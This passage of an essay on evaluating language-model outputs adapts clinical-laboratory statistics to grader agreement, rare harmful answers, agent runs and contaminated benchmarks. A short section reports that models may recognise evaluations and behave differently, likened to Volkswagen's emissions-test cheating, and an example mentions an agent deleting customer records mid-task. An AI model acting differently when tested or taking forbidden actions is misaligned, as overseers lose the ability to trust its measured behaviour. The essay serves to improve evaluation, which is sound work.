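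The surgeons' judgement is also the measuring instrument here, and its precision is unknown. Because they classified the answers jointly, the study doesn't show how often they would have disagreed. When they separately graded the completeness of answers, their weighted kappa was 0.651, which suggests that independent judgements of equivalence would have differed too. Small differences between answers can also add up. A grader may judge "see a doctor today" equivalent to "see a doctor in the next day or two", and the second equivalent to "see a doctor this week", but the first and last are different advice for someone coughing up blood. Graders should compare every pair of answers, or compare each answer with a written list of key points.

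The surgeons graded accuracy only on the first answer to each question, so the study does not show how accurate the later answers were.

### Several good answers

A blood sample has one true glucose concentration, but a question may have several good answers. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot ten times for one change that would help lower mildly raised blood pressure, and it recommends less salt six times and more exercise four times. None of the answers is wrong, but the advice differs in 53% of the pairs of answers.

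Clinical laboratories have a partial model for this situation. Nordin and colleagues define a coverage set as a set of values that contains the true one with a stated probability, such as two species of bacteria that might be causing an infection. An evaluator can list the acceptable answers, then report both the share of answers in that set and the share of pairs of answers that differ. For the blood pressure question, these are 100% and 53%.

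The analogy is loose because the laboratory's set reflects uncertainty about a single true value, while several answers to the patient may all be right. Nobody can list every good answer to a broad question, so people have to review answers outside the set before counting them as errors. Two acceptable answers can also cause harm together. If a patient asks twice and the model recommends a different painkiller each time, taking both might be dangerous. For such questions, the developer has a reason to want consistency even among good answers.

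### When users want variety

In an assay, less scatter is always better, but a teacher who asks a model for 20 practice cases on diabetes does not want the same patient 20 times. Someone who asks for ideas for a story or a research project also wants variety.

The evaluator can separate the features that must stay constant from those that should vary. Every practice case must describe a patient who has diabetes, so the evaluator reports the pass rate for that requirement. The patients' ages, symptoms and circumstances should differ, so the evaluator sets a minimum for their spread instead of a maximum. Entropy can again be used to measure the spread. If the 20 cases fall evenly into four types, the entropy is 2 and the effective number of types is 2² = 4. If 17 cases are of one type and the other three types have one case each, the entropy is 0.85 and the effective number is only 1.8.

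The evaluator has to choose the types. A model can raise its variety score by writing implausible cases, so the evaluator should count variety only among the cases that pass.

### Rare harmful answers

An average similarity score is a poor summary if one answer in a hundred could kill someone. Suppose a model answers a question 100 times, and one answer is harmful because it omits the word "not". Suppose also that the cosine similarity is 0.98 between any two correct answers and 0.90 between a correct answer and the harmful one. Only 99 of the 4,950 pairs include the harmful answer, so the average cosine is 0.978. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is 0.989, compared with 0.990 if all 100 answers were correct.

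The evaluator should count harmful answers separately, by type and severity, and report an upper limit on their rate. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in 10,000 is harmful, an evaluator needs about 30,000 independent answers with no failures. At that rate, a service that handles a million questions a day could still give 100 harmful answers daily. The test also needs many different questions, rather than repeated answers to a few, because the failures may all come from questions that nobody included.

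People cannot read 30,000 answers closely, so an automated judge has to screen them. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, about ten of every eleven flagged answers will be false alarms, even if the judge misses nothing. People can check the flagged answers, but they also need to read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many harmful answers the judge misses. Testers can find failures more efficiently by writing difficult or hostile prompts. This helps the developer fix faults, but it does not measure how often ordinary users would encounter them.

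### Conversations and agent tasks

A laboratory can measure ten portions of the same plasma because one reading does not alter the next portion. In a long conversation, the model's first reply influences what the user says next, so two runs may soon be about different subjects. Two runs of an agent can also diverge if it opens a different file at an early step. Comparing step 15 of one run with step 15 of the other is then like comparing samples from two patients. If two runs of a 20-step task have a 3% chance of diverging at each step, they have only a 54% chance of finishing without diverging.

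An evaluator can compare the end results instead. If an agent converts a database, the evaluator checks whether the finished database works, whatever steps the agent took. The usual success rates and variance components apply to that outcome. But two runs with the same result may differ in ways that matter, for instance if one agent deleted the customer's records and then restored them from a backup. The evaluator should therefore also count forbidden actions during each run.

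For conversations, the evaluator can freeze the history and repeat only the next reply. *Semantic Variability of Replies Across LLMs* (2026) uses this design to compare four OpenAI models. Each model writes 100 replies to the same message, once with the earlier turns of the conversation and once without them. Freezing the history restores something like repeatability conditions, because every reply starts from the same point. However, it cannot measure how the model's own mistakes would build up over a conversation. Measuring that requires complete conversations with real or simulated users, who add another source of variation.

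### Tests that a model has seen or can recognise

A language model may have been trained on the test questions and answers, whereas a plasma control sample contains no record of its expected value. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports OpenAI's disclosure that several standard benchmarks had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data. Repeating the test does not solve this, because a memorised answer can be extremely repeatable.

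Evaluators can use private questions, as Shyr and colleagues did with the 90 rare-disease cases, or keep writing new ones. Private cases rule out memorized answers as an explanation for a high score, but they do not show how much memorization contributed to scores on the public questions. The rare-disease cases were also longer and harder than the exam questions, so any difference in scores between the two sets could have several causes. A better test would pair each public question with a new one of similar difficulty. Private questions lose their value if the developer later trains on logs that contain them.

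A model may also detect that it is being tested, even when the test is new to it. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology reports evidence that leading models can sometimes do this and identify the evaluation's purpose. It compares the risk to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected an emissions test and changed the car's performance until the test was over. Laboratory staff might likewise take special care with a proficiency sample, so they must treat it like a patient's specimen.

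The closest equivalent for a model is to make test cases indistinguishable from ordinary use. An evaluator could mix test items with real requests, taken with users' permission and stripped of identifying details, and have graders score the answers without knowing which requests were real. If the graders find harmful advice in 2 of 2,000 answers to test items and 40 of 2,000 answers to comparable real requests, the test underestimates how often the model gives harmful advice in ordinary use. The model may have recognized the test items, or the test items may have differed from the real requests in some other way, and the evaluator would have to find out which. Even if the rates match, the model may behave differently in situations the sample did not include.

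The essay also proposes that benchmarks should expire unless someone periodically shows that they still track what they are meant to track. Laboratories already put expiry dates on reagents, and the idea transfers well. The essay's claim that every metric must decay under pressure is harder to establish, but evaluators can watch for the signs it lists, such as scores that suddenly reach the ceiling or improve without any benefit in real use.

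### Which statistics still work

The table runs from outputs that behave most like an assay result to those that behave least like one.

| Output | Laboratory statistics that still work | What the evaluator must add |
|---|---|---|
| Number extracted from text, such as a dose | Bias, standard deviation, within-laboratory precision | A count of answers with no usable number |
| Yes-or-no answer | Rates of missed and false positives, agreement between runs | The mix of cases expected in use |
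| Category from a fixed list, such as a diagnosis | Share of correct answers, entropy, share of pairs that differ | A judgement of how serious each mix-up is |
| Grade on a rubric | Weighted kappa, ICC | Counts of each grade and a check for biased graders |
| Short explanation with one correct message | Share of questions with equivalent answers | Independent expert judgements of equivalence |
| Long advice with several good versions | Precision of extracted facts, share of acceptable answers | A separate count of harmful answers |
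| Stories, ideas or practice cases | Pass rate for fixed requirements | A minimum level of variety |
| Agent task | Success rate and variance components of the end result | A review of the actions taken on the way |
| Free conversation | Rates of defined failures, repeatability of the next reply after a frozen history | Human review of whole conversations |
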